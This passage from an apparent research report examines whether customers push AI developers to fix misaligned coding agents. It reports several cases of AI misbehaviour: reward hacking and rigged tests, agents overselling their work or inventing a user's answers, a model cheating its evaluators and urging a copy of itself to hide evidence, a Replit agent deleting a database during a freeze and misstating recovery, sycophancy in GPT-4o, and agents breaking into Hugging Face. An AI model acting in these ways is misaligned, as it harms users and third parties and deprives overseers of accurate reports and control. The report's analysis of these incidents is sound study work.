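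Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a benchmark of programming tasks, and the reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution. A model can't cheat this way on a new bug in a customer's software, because nobody has published a fix, but the customer may have chosen the model because of its benchmark score. Cursor is also a large customer, since it builds its product on other companies' models, and it warned other buyers by publishing the result. Klein and Leffler's argument about repeat business depends on buyers sharing information like this.

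### Reports from users

*3,607 Reasons to Review Your Codex CLI Configuration* (2026) describes a public database of thousands of incidents that users encountered in ordinary use and reported on GitHub, X and the forums Hacker News and LessWrong between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model sorted each report into one or more of 14 categories and rated how serious the incident was. Nobody checked whether every report was genuine.

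In 43% of the reports, an agent did its task and also did something it had no permission to do. Agents deleted or damaged something in 17% and tampered with tests in 1.2%. About four in five incidents were negligible or easy to recover from, while 17% caused significant harm and 3.4% caused severe or irreversible harm.

The count can't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many times people used them without posting a complaint. There was about one report for every 2,800 sessions if people ran 10 million sessions, but one for every 277,000 if they ran a billion. An increase in reports could also just mean that more people were using agents. People are more likely to post about dramatic failures, so the share of reports in each category may be misleading too.

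The database is better evidence of what customers notice. Users can easily see that a folder has been deleted, but they may not discover a rigged test because the program appears to pass. The small share of reports about test tampering could mean that agents rarely do it or that users rarely find out. A developer that based its priorities on these complaints would put much more effort into preventing unwanted actions than rigged tests.

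To measure how often coding agents misbehave, the research organisation Transluce searched 8,600 complete, real coding sessions from a public dataset and its own work. It published the results in August 2026 as *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. Transluce used a language model to find agents that claimed more success than they had achieved or that weakened a review process without permission. It then used a second model to generate arguments against every case the first had rated severe. Severe cases had to be flagrant or have serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into a live product.

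The researchers found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions and severe evasion of review in 1.9%. In one session, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a design, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up a choice for each question and recorded them as the user's decisions. The user was confused and asked where the answers had come from.

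At a rate of 1.8%, a company that runs 50 sessions a day would have about one severe case of overselling a day. That is often enough to matter commercially, if someone reads the transcripts. But the rates varied a lot across users and sessions. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of evading review, possibly because that user had set explicit review rules for the agents to break. Many other sessions had no review process to evade. It is also unclear from these sessions whether newer models are better, because people used different models for different work.

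### One model, three measurements

The most striking example of cheating affecting a measurement comes from METR (2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

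METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval is so wide because the exclusion removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the lowest figure to that of the older Claude Opus 4.6. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

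This makes it harder for customers to reward honest work. A developer could advertise a score with the cheating included, and buyers couldn't easily tell it from an honest score. A rival with a more honest model and a lower score would be in the same position as the owner of a good used car in Akerlof's example. METR's tests help buyers, but OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication because METR had used confidential information. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

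METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's faults were so obvious. OpenAI had caught the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour through its monitoring and had passed on what it found, so METR thinks more dangerous tendencies would probably have come to light too. It would be more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Sol already reasoned about how METR was testing it, and in incidents that OpenAI reported, the model tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

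### Falls between generations, and their causes

Anthropic has reported less cheating in some of its newer models. According to the Claude 4 system card, the report Anthropic published with the models, Claude Opus 4 wrote expected answers directly into its code 67% less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tended to rig tests. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 69% less often. Members of the community around Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, quoted this result in a discussion.

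A reader's summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, *Reward Hacking*, has figures that are easier to interpret because the tasks were impossible:

| Impossible tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 cheated | Claude Mythos Preview cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no instruction about cheating | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, told not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer, neutral instruction | 24.0% | 13.3% |
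| Using a computer, told not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

No model can solve an impossible task honestly, so s is zero and the cheating rate equals q, the model's willingness to cheat when stuck. The rate therefore can't have fallen because Mythos Preview was better at the tasks. Mythos Preview also responded much more to being told not to cheat, which is useful to customers because they can write that instruction themselves. However, a more capable model might have recognised that the tasks were tests. If so, it could still cheat in ordinary work.

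The improvement hasn't been steady. Anthropic said that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had about as low an overall rate of misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, but that some kinds had increased. According to Rogero, the model tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a difficult benchmark, when METR tested it that February and March.

Claude Opus 5 followed in July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports the company's best results yet on an automated audit of model behaviour. Anthropic also monitored its own use of Opus 5 and found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs checked. But in a surprising number of cases the model stated an answer confidently when it was unsure, and it made up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, although it was more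 accurate overall.

Customer complaints alone don't seem to explain these results. Made-up facts are among the most common complaints, and they became slightly more frequent. The audit covers behavior that few customers pay for, such as refusing to help with misuse and following Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, so Anthropic's own aims probably explain some of the progress there. But customers may care more about a model's overall accuracy, which did improve, and a single release is weak evidence of a company's motives.

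The uneven progress that Rabanser and colleagues measured is also hard to attribute to customers. Businesses want agents that follow their rules and give the same result each time, but consistency hardly improved. Perhaps developers were responding to demand in both cases and consistency was harder to fix. Capability may also explain some of the unevenness, since larger models were generally better calibrated and safer but often less consistent. AISI thinks cheating depends heavily on training techniques, including alignment training, as well as on capability. That means developers can affect how much their models cheat, but it doesn't show why they choose to do so.

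A better test would give successive models the same tasks and compare faults that are equally serious but differ in how easily customers notice them. If developers were mostly responding to customers, the noticeable faults should become rarer first. If both kinds fell at the same rate, greater capability or the developer's own aims would be a more likely explanation. This test would still miss cheating that newer models had learned to hide. METR says ruling this out would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release testing doesn't provide.

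## What buyers, contracts and insurers show

Scores for released models can't show whether customers caused the improvements, so this section looks at what customers tell researchers about their worries, how they use agents they don't trust, and what their contracts say about who pays when an agent goes wrong. Vendors paid for many of the surveys, and a company that sells controls for AI agents benefits from reporting that buyers want more control. When vendors with different products get similar answers, the overall finding is probably right, even if the exact percentages are off.

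### What buyers say

Engineers who build agents on other companies' models are customers of the AI developers, and they see the models' failures directly. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main results come from the 86 survey responses about agents in production or in a pilot. Of these respondents, 38% ranked core technical performance as their top priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Core technical performance includes robustness and the ability to handle more users as well as reliability, so the 38% figure somewhat overstates the demand for reliability alone.

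The reliability problems these engineers described in interviews were mostly ones of competence and fit with existing systems. Teams had no ready-made tests for their own tasks and relied on experts' opinions while they wrote some. Agents made more mistakes as tasks became more complex, and old software with strict security rules limited what they could do. An agent that consistently worked towards the wrong goal would not have stood out among these problems.

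The sample leans towards people who attend agent-building events at Berkeley or know the researchers. Respondents could also skip any question, so some results come from only a few dozen answers.

Anthropic put a broader question to its own users. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 account holders in 159 countries during one week of December 2025. After asking what they hoped for from AI, it asked whether there were any ways in which AI could develop that would go against that vision or their values. Claude then sorted the answers, and one person's answer could count under several headings:

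| Concern | Share of people who raised it |
|---|---|
| Unreliability, such as made-up facts and the work of checking them | 26.7% |
| Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Loss of human autonomy | 21.9% |
| Too many restrictions on AI | 11.7% |
| Sycophancy | 10.8% |
| Existential risk, including AI misaligned with humanity | 6.7% |

People complained most about problems they had experienced themselves. Across the whole interview, 37% mentioned unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, and about four in five of them had experienced it first-hand. Flattery came up much less often, which fits the experiments in which many people mistook a flattering model for an objective one. Slightly more people objected to restrictions than to flattery, so a developer that simply followed its users' complaints would face at least as much pressure to loosen restrictions as to reduce flattery.

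Everyone in this sample had kept a Claude account, so the sample left out people who had given up on AI because it was unreliable.

Managers are wary too. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders in July 2025, with sponsorship from Amazon Web Services and Workato, which sells automation software. Only 6% fully trusted AI agents to run core processes from end to end. According to Fortune (2025), 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks and 39% kept them to supervised or non-core work. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 82% of the 1,100 developers and technology professionals who answered a Stack Overflow survey worried about agents' accuracy and security.

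Buyers can say in a survey that they are worried without having to act on it. A developer deciding whether to spend $40 million on a repair needs to know what buyers will do if the problem isn't fixed, and many respond in ways other than leaving.

### Restrict the agent, check it or hire help

A business with an unreliable agent can demand a better model, but it can also limit the damage the agent's mistakes do. Pan and colleagues found that most teams limit the damage. In their survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 teams they interviewed, people set the sequence of tasks in advance and the agent only carried out each one. Some agents could read company data but could not change anything. One investigated faults in a live service and wrote reports, and engineers decided how to respond.

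People also do most of the checking. Of the 31 practitioners who answered the question about evaluation, 74% relied on a person to judge whether the agent's work was correct. With so few answers, the true share could be anywhere from 60% to almost 90%, but the interviews suggest the same pattern. Programmers can run tests on an agent's code, but a team whose agent prepares insurance approvals for doctors learns of some mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays for patients.

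Other businesses pay for expertise. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic become AI consultants as enterprise customers struggle* describes how the French retailer Fnac tested customer service agents built on OpenAI's and Google's models, and found that they often confused one serial number with another. The agents reportedly worked only after AI21 Labs helped. The article also says OpenAI plans to add hundreds of engineers to its consulting team of about 60, who adapt models and build agents for customers. Demand for reliability did reach the developer here, and OpenAI responded by selling help with installation. Fixing one customer's agent this way does not necessarily change the model that everyone else uses.

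Controls can weaken the developer's incentive to fix the model because they partly substitute for a better one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wrong refunds cost the shoe shop $10,000 a month. The manager would pay up to that much for an agent that never made them. Now she hires a part-time clerk for $2,000 a month to approve the larger refunds, and the losses fall to $1,000. A perfect agent would now save her only the clerk's wages and the remaining losses, or $3,000 a month, so the most the developer could charge her for the repair has fallen by 70%.

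The developer still has some incentive to fix the model, and across a whole industry that incentive may be large. In a survey for Sinch, a company that sells communications software, 84% of AI engineering teams spent at least half their time on safety infrastructure, according to ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service*. A developer whose model needed less of this work would have a good sales argument. But a manager who has a clerk checking the agent's work can dismiss the clerk only when she is confident that the agent no longer needs one. She can't judge that from the agent's record if the clerk has been catching its mistakes before they had any effect.

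Buyers seem to think of trust largely as a matter of controls. Caylent's *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026) reports a survey of 200 senior leaders at large North American companies, 83% of whom rated guardrails at least as important as the model's intelligence for speeding up adoption. Caylent helps companies install such systems, so it has an interest in the answer. In a KPMG survey covered by CIO Dive, the share of leaders who limited agents' access to sensitive data rose from 45% to 63% within a quarter. This evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that businesses will insist on controlling their AI.

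The controls may also be weaker in practice than on paper. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports on a Vanson Bourne survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. More than half said their AI could act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without approval, and 45% believed their people used AI output without checking it. These answers reflect managers' perceptions, which may be wrong. Still, 87% wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, and 87% wanted faster approval to keep up with competitors, so many wanted both.

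### A fall in trust, measured twice

In a July 2026 VentureBeat survey of people at companies that use autonomous agents, 75% said their companies already let some changes to live software go ahead based on automated tests, without human review, or were preparing to within a year. In August the figure was 56%. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

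Each VentureBeat survey drew a separate, self-selected group of its readers and panel members, as Plumb (2026) explains in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*. The August group had 140 people. About 118 of them worked at companies that use autonomous agents, and in a sample that size, chance alone could move the result by about nine percentage points either way. The August group also had a higher proportion of people with the final say over AI purchases, 53% compared with 44%. That doesn't explain the fall, because the share dropped even further among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%.

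The July figure may have been unusually high. In another wave of the same research, republished by Machine Learning Times, two thirds of companies allowed such changes or were working towards them, although that figure may include companies without autonomous agents. A fall to 56% from two thirds would be much less striking than one from 75%. The surveys also don't show why people became more cautious, if they did.

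One possible reason is that the tests miss too many problems. In August, 61% of respondents whose companies test AI before release said that an agent or AI feature had passed and then failed in front of customers within the past year. This partly supports the claim about customers, since buyers noticed the failures and many were unwilling to remove human approval. But their priorities for increased spending hardly changed. Asked which single area of reliability spending would grow most, 30% chose human review, 26% chose tools for watching live systems, and 11% chose safety and policy evaluation, down from 16% in July. Safety and policy evaluation, which includes testing whether an agent refuses when it should and keeps to its rules, is the closest of these options to a test for misalignment. It tied for last with the option of no increase.

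### Cancelled agents and rising budgets

Some buyers do reject agents outright. In January 2026, Sinch surveyed 2,527 executives responsible for their companies' AI communications, and 74% said they had rolled back or cancelled at least one customer-facing agent after what Sinch calls a governance failure. IT Brew's *AI customer communications agents have a governance problem* lists the main reasons as leaks of personal data (31%) and false statements to real customers (22%). Another 16% said they couldn't audit what the agent had done.

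If these answers are accurate, many buyers notice failures and act on them. But 98% of the companies were also increasing their investment in AI that year, so at least 72% must have both acted on a failure and raised their investment. A cancelled agent costs the developer some revenue, but the same customer's growing budget may more than make up for it. Some of the new money goes elsewhere, since more companies reported investing in trust, security and compliance (75%) than in the AI itself (63%).

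Sinch sells infrastructure with built-in guardrails and recommends a strong infrastructure provider as the remedy, so it has a commercial interest in the high figure. A rollback can also mean anything from a few days on an older version to the end of the project. A more informative result than the headline is that 81% of companies that described their guardrails as fully mature had rolled back an agent, compared with 74% overall. Sinch attributes this to better monitoring, which finds failures that other companies miss. That would mean many of the companies with no rollback have undetected failures rather than good agents. Alternatively, companies may build better guardrails after an agent has failed.

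In another vendor's survey, described in Global Security Mag's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, 65% of organisations said an agent had acted outside its intended scope. For 29% this did measurable harm to the business, and the other 36% caught it in time. Only about 4% first heard of the problem from a customer or an outside partner. Cequence, which sells a product for monitoring agents, presents the results as evidence of poor control, but they also suggest that when companies know about a problem, they have usually detected it themselves. However, companies can't report failures they never found, and outsiders can't alert a company if they don't know its agent harmed them.

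SnapLogic's *New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects* (2026) reports that over half of 1,000 IT decision-makers surveyed had dropped AI projects because the business value was unclear. Half felt pressure to keep investing in agents even when they couldn't easily show that the agents were worth it. Such a buyer is slow to punish a disappointing supplier, because her superiors want her to use AI. If she can't measure an agent's benefits, she will also struggle to measure the harm its faults do.

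### The cost of leaving

A buyer who wants to leave has to move a working application to another model. In October 2026, VentureBeat asked people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees whether their company had replaced the model in a live AI system during the past year while keeping the rest of the application. The results come from Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*:

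- 47% had replaced a model.
- Of those, 70% needed a few weeks or more of extra engineering, and 36% needed more than a month. Only 13% found it almost effortless.
- 55% said the new model did as well as the old one or better. The other 45% had to rework the application because performance dropped, or went back to the original model.

Nearly half of the buyers had replaced a model, which gives some support to the claim about customers. But these figures include companies that moved to a newer model from the same developer, which may reward that developer rather than punish it. VentureBeat also didn't ask why companies switched, and some may only have wanted a lower price. The 53% who hadn't replaced a model may have been content, or may have decided that switching was too much work. If many of them decided that, switching is harder on average than these results suggest.

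Much of the work of switching models arises because engineers build around the model they started with. Pan and colleagues found that instructions, tests and surrounding software all come to depend on how one model behaves, and that some teams run an old model alongside its replacement because the new one would break their agent. PayPal has cut back on fine-tuning, which means further training a model on the company's own examples, partly because it would have to repeat the work for each new model. In IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier*, the Forrester analyst Mike Gualtieri warns that even two models from the same company may interpret the same instructions differently. A pricing agent might cut a price by mistake and sell 10,000 items before anyone noticed.

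Suppose that moving the shoe shop to another agent takes two engineers six weeks at $4,000 a week each, or $48,000. If the fault costs the shop $1,500 a month, the move pays for itself after 32 months. Long before then, the present supplier will probably have released several new models, any of which might fix the fault, so the shop's owner is better off waiting. The supplier can safely leave unfixed any fault that costs her less than moving would. The cost of moving therefore lowers s in the repair rule, the share of customers who leave once they have noticed a fault.

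Contracts can further raise the cost of leaving a vendor. According to a machine-written summary of ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, fees are non-refundable by default and customers who agree to a minimum spend are bound to it. In a 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI promised to notify customers if an update materially reduced what the service could do. An update that made the agent less honest but equally capable might not require notice. Kjell Carlsson, an analyst at Gartner, advises buyers to avoid long AI contracts and to include exit terms in the contracts they sign.

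Buyers have found some ways to make switching suppliers easier. 6sense, which sells software to sales teams, tests each new agent in seven areas and can rerun the tests when it considers another model, to see what has changed. Tests like these make a buyer more likely to notice a fault and make it easier to switch after finding one. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the median large company runs three platforms for coordinating agents, partly because it doesn't fully trust any one vendor. A company starting a new project has no old application to move, so it can give the work to a different supplier straight away. A developer with a poor reputation may therefore lose future business even while its existing customers stay.

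### Sales during a bad summer

If customers punished misbehaviour heavily, it might show in revenue. On 13 August 2026, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, in The Business Times, put OpenAI's run rate, a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year, at more than $40 billion. Over the following weeks, the press widely covered how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 29 September the figure was near $70 billion, according to unnamed sources quoted in the Axios report *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*.

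On their face, these numbers suggest that customers didn't mind, but they are too weak to prove it. Both come from press reports, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about the second. A rise of around 70% in under seven weeks would be extraordinary, so part of it may come from the two numbers counting different things.

Even exact figures couldn't show what OpenAI's sales would have been without the bad news. If the break-in had cost it 5% of its sales, a run rate of $70 billion would otherwise have been about $74 billion, and nobody could detect that difference in a business growing so fast. Large customers also commit their spending in advance and take weeks to change models, so some could have decided to leave but still have been paying in September.

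Hugging Face was an outsider in this episode, and OpenAI's customers lost nothing by it. Growing sales may mean that buyers respond only to harm that reaches them. They may also mean that buyers cared but were satisfied with what OpenAI did afterwards, or that they had concluded rival models were no safer.

### What the contracts promise

When an agent causes a loss, how much the buyer can recover from the developer depends on their contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover businesses that build on its models. Under the liability clause, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, neither side owes the other anything for indirect losses, including lost profits, revenue, goodwill or data, with some exceptions. Liability for other losses is capped at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The May 2026 version in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business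 Terms* (2026) similarly limits OpenAI's liability to the customer's payments over 12 months or $100, whichever is greater.

Suppose the shoe shop pays $2,000 a month for its agent, under terms like these, and the agent sends $300,000 to the wrong people. The shop can recover at most $24,000 from the developer, or 8% of the loss. If shoppers then stop trusting the shop, it can recover nothing for the lost sales. Clauses like these are common in business software, and a developer that had to cover every customer's losses in full would have to charge much more. Courts may refuse to enforce a cap that local law doesn't allow, and a large customer may be able to negotiate a better one.

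The cap has a mixed effect on incentives. Because the shop bears most of its own losses, it has strong reason to choose its agent carefully and limit what the agent can do. But those losses affect the developer little except through future sales. If the manager doesn't trace the loss to the agent, or can't afford to switch, the cap leaves the developer with little other incentive to prevent such losses. That incentive may be even weaker for the newest products, since ConductAtlas quotes a term under which OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services.

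Disputes with OpenAI also go to binding arbitration rather than court, according to the machine-written summary of its terms. Arbitration is usually private. In Klein and Leffler's model, a firm stays honest because every customer learns when it has cheated one of them, but other customers don't hear about a dispute that is settled privately.

Outsiders, however, never agreed to the cap. If thieves use the refund agent to empty strangers' card accounts, the cardholders can try to sue the shop or the developer for the whole amount, and whether they succeed depends on their country's law. If they win against the shop, the shop's claim on the developer is still subject to the contract. Verdon argued that making whoever deploys an AI system liable would lead buyers to insist on safe ones. Under these terms the deployer may be liable, but the developer's incentive comes mainly from the risk of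 lost sales, and only if the deployer stays in business and can switch to another supplier.

Developers can agree to cover claims that outsiders bring against customers, and they have done so for intellectual property. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) protect customers who use its API against claims that a model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, subject to exceptions. This contract moves the loss of an outsider, the copyright holder, back to the developer. A similar promise about an agent's unauthorised payments would give the developer a direct reason to prevent them, whether or not any customer noticed.

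### What insurers will cover

Insurance against an agent's mistakes could provide some of the incentive that customers can't, if insurers charge careless developers and buyers more. Some insurers sell such policies. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. A policy might pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Such cover rewards steady performance, which is part of reliability. It would do little about the refund agent's false promises, because the agent has made them from the start, so its performance never drops.

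Other insurers have been taking steps that would let them exclude AI-related claims. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, for use from January 2026. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion then. A shop whose policy contains such an exclusion bears the loss itself unless it buys separate cover, so it has another reason to demand a dependable agent or not use one. The exclusion could also leave a cardholder who wins in court unpaid, if the shop can't afford the damages.

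Insurers mainly fear many losses at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company whose agent went wrong, but not thousands of losses caused together by a single fault in a developer's model. Insurers usually rely on most customers not having an accident in the same year. If a thousand shops each have an independent 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year, about ten of them will claim in a typical year, and an insurer can plan to pay $10 million. If all thousand use the same agent and share a 1% chance of the same fault, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year when the fault occurs. The same premium covers the average in both cases, but the insurer can be fairly sure of surviving only when the losses are independent.

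Developers have had trouble buying enough cover for themselves. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of its sources put the amount much lower. The payment attack in the earlier example would cost outsiders $1 trillion, and $300 million would cover 0.03% of that. If OpenAI's whole reported run rate of $70 billion came from businesses whose contracts capped claims at a year's fees, and every one of them claimed the full amount, they would recover the equivalent of 7% of the $1 trillion. Outsiders could pursue the developer's remaining assets, but the developer couldn't pay damages beyond those.

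## Cases of harm to customers and harm to others

Under their contracts, developers pay for little of the harm their agents do, so their responses to real failures are a useful test of whether customer demand gives them an incentive to fix misalignment. Five facts matter in each case: whom the failure harmed, who noticed it first, how long the repair took, who forced the developer to act, and what commercial loss anyone has documented. In the first three cases, the harm fell mainly on people who used the product. In the next three, it fell on organisations that had no part in the tests and research that harmed them. The last two cases are decisions about whether to give up sales or speed for safety.

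### Rigged tests in customers' code

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. When the model repeatedly failed to get a program working, it sometimes wrote the expected test answers directly into the code, or changed the tests to match the program. The customer then saw every test pass even though the program didn't work.

According to Anthropic's report on the model, automated monitors caught the problem in training records, while trial users missed it because it was rare in normal use. The company traced it to reward hacking, partly fixed it and released the model. It disclosed the problem and told customers how to reduce it, such as by explicitly asking for general solutions and watching for unexpected changes to test files. Programmers who used the model in Anthropic's coding tool still found that it kept proposing to delete tests or hard-code their expected answers.

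A much larger improvement came about three months later, with Claude 4. The average reductions of 67% and 69% mentioned earlier come from several tests with quite different results, which Anthropic also published:

| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated | Claude Opus 4 cheated | Claude Sonnet 4 cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard coding problems, judged by a monitor | 44% | 9% | 4% |
| Hard coding problems, judged by hidden tests | 23% | 13% | 12% |
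| Impossible tasks, no instruction about cheating | 78% | 51% | 51% |
| Impossible tasks, told not to cheat | 80% | 19% | 7% |

The new models still cheated on half of the impossible tasks unless someone told them not to. The biggest change was that they usually obeyed that instruction. In one task, the models had to write a function that calculates integrals, but one of the four tests contained a wrong answer. The instructions were to report any incorrect test and not to write test answers into the code. Opus 4 reported the faulty test, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a correct function, added a line that returned the wrong answer for that test, and said that all the tests had passed.

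These figures are Anthropic's measurements of its own products. The company first reported Opus 4's rate in the last row as 5%, then found an error and corrected it to 19%.

Besides training the finished model to behave well in conversation, Anthropic closed loopholes in the training tasks, made the instructions in those tasks match what earned a reward, trained reviewers to recognise cheating, and tested for it throughout training. These changes at least partly addressed the cause. But the problem didn't go away, as the figures for Claude Mythos Preview in *Reward Hacking* show.

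Customers probably had some influence, although no one has documented lost sales. Capacity, a trade publication, reported Anthropic's claim that the new models were 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use shortcuts or loopholes, so the company evidently thought buyers would care. However, its staff had found the fault and started work on it before any customer could complain. They also had their own reasons to continue, since Anthropic uses its models to write code.

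### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with an AI agent made by Replit. After nine days the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. It did this during a freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. By SaaStr's count, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he restored it himself.

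The damage was smaller than the headlines suggested. The records were real, but the app was only a demonstration, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

Lemkin described the deletion on 18 July in a post reproduced by The Stack. Two days later Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called it unacceptable and said the company had worked through the weekend on a fix. In a post quoted by NDTV, he also promised a refund and an investigation. The response was quick, but the failure was obvious, only one product could have caused it, and Lemkin had a large audience. A customer without a large audience might have waited longer.

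Replit made four changes:

- It began giving each app separate databases for development and for live use, with the agent confined to the first.
- It improved the system for restoring earlier versions of a project.
- It gave the agent access to Replit's own documentation, so that it could describe the recovery options correctly.
- It started building a mode in which the agent can discuss a plan but can't change anything.

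The first, second and fourth changes limit the damage an agent can do but don't make it more likely to obey a freeze. SaaStr complained afterwards that the platform still had no way to enforce one. Lemkin couldn't tell whether the agent made false statements about recovery out of ignorance or because it tends to invent explanations when something goes wrong. The third change will prevent such statements only if the cause was ignorance.

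Customer pressure clearly worked here, though it mostly led Replit to control the agent, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted. For Lemkin, that may be nearly as good as an obedient agent, because his data is safe either way. It helps someone less if they give a similar agent access to systems that Replit doesn't manage.

The only documented cost to Replit was the promised refund. Lemkin asked publicly how anyone could use such a tool in live systems, but a few days later he told Fortune (2025) that these tools would eventually be good enough. He also said that, knowing now that they "lie", he would have challenged the agent's account. A customer who checks what the tool reports has less reason to leave, as with the shoe shop after it hired a clerk.

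### An update that test users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o sycophantic. The case is unusual because customers helped both to cause the fault and to end it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how.

OpenAI had combined several changes to the model's training, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to answers. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The resulting model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

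Before launch, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new version, and they seemed to like it. Its standard tests also looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable figures from users and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Users' complaints helped persuade OpenAI to act, and press attention probably did too. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the episode a big story and said that several journalists had already contacted him about it.

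A test with real customers favoured a version that the public rejected within two days, possibly because the test looked at averages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that most people slightly prefer the flattering version but one in 100 finds it disturbing. In a trial with 10,000 users, those 100 people barely affect the average. If 100 million people then receive the update, a million will find it disturbing, and some will post examples that the satisfied majority recognises. Public complaints can therefore reveal a fault that a company's measurements of customer satisfaction miss, but only after the launch and only if the examples are easy to recognise.

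OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches. It also said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when trial users liked the model. Until then it had used its tests for deception and made-up facts mostly to track progress. OpenAI was committing to give customers' immediate preferences less weight, after following those preferences had resulted in an embarrassing mistake. There is no documented loss of sales.

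In April 2025, complaints led OpenAI to withdraw a flattering update to GPT-4o, but in August customers pushed in the other direction. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to the older model, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. This was not the version withdrawn in April, and people had ordinary reasons to miss it, such as its writing style or work they had built around it. But much of its appeal was its warmth, and many critics still thought it too agreeable.

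### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an OpenAI test harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in it. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August.

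OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. This motive resembles the one behind rigged tests in customers' code, since in both cases the AI pursued a score at the expense of what its developer wanted. A developer that fixed this behavior to please programmers might also have protected Hugging Face. Hugging Face bore the harm and noticed it first, while customers noticed nothing in their own use of the product.

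OpenAI spent months on the repair. In August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, lists the longer-lasting changes. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It isolates them from the rest of its computers and has teams of its strongest models try to break out, to find weaknesses. It monitors all internal uses in which a model has tools. Each model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers.

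OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases. Most are containment measures, which the company says it needs because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. But it also requires stronger evidence during training that a model behaves as intended, which might lead it to find and remove some causes of misalignment.

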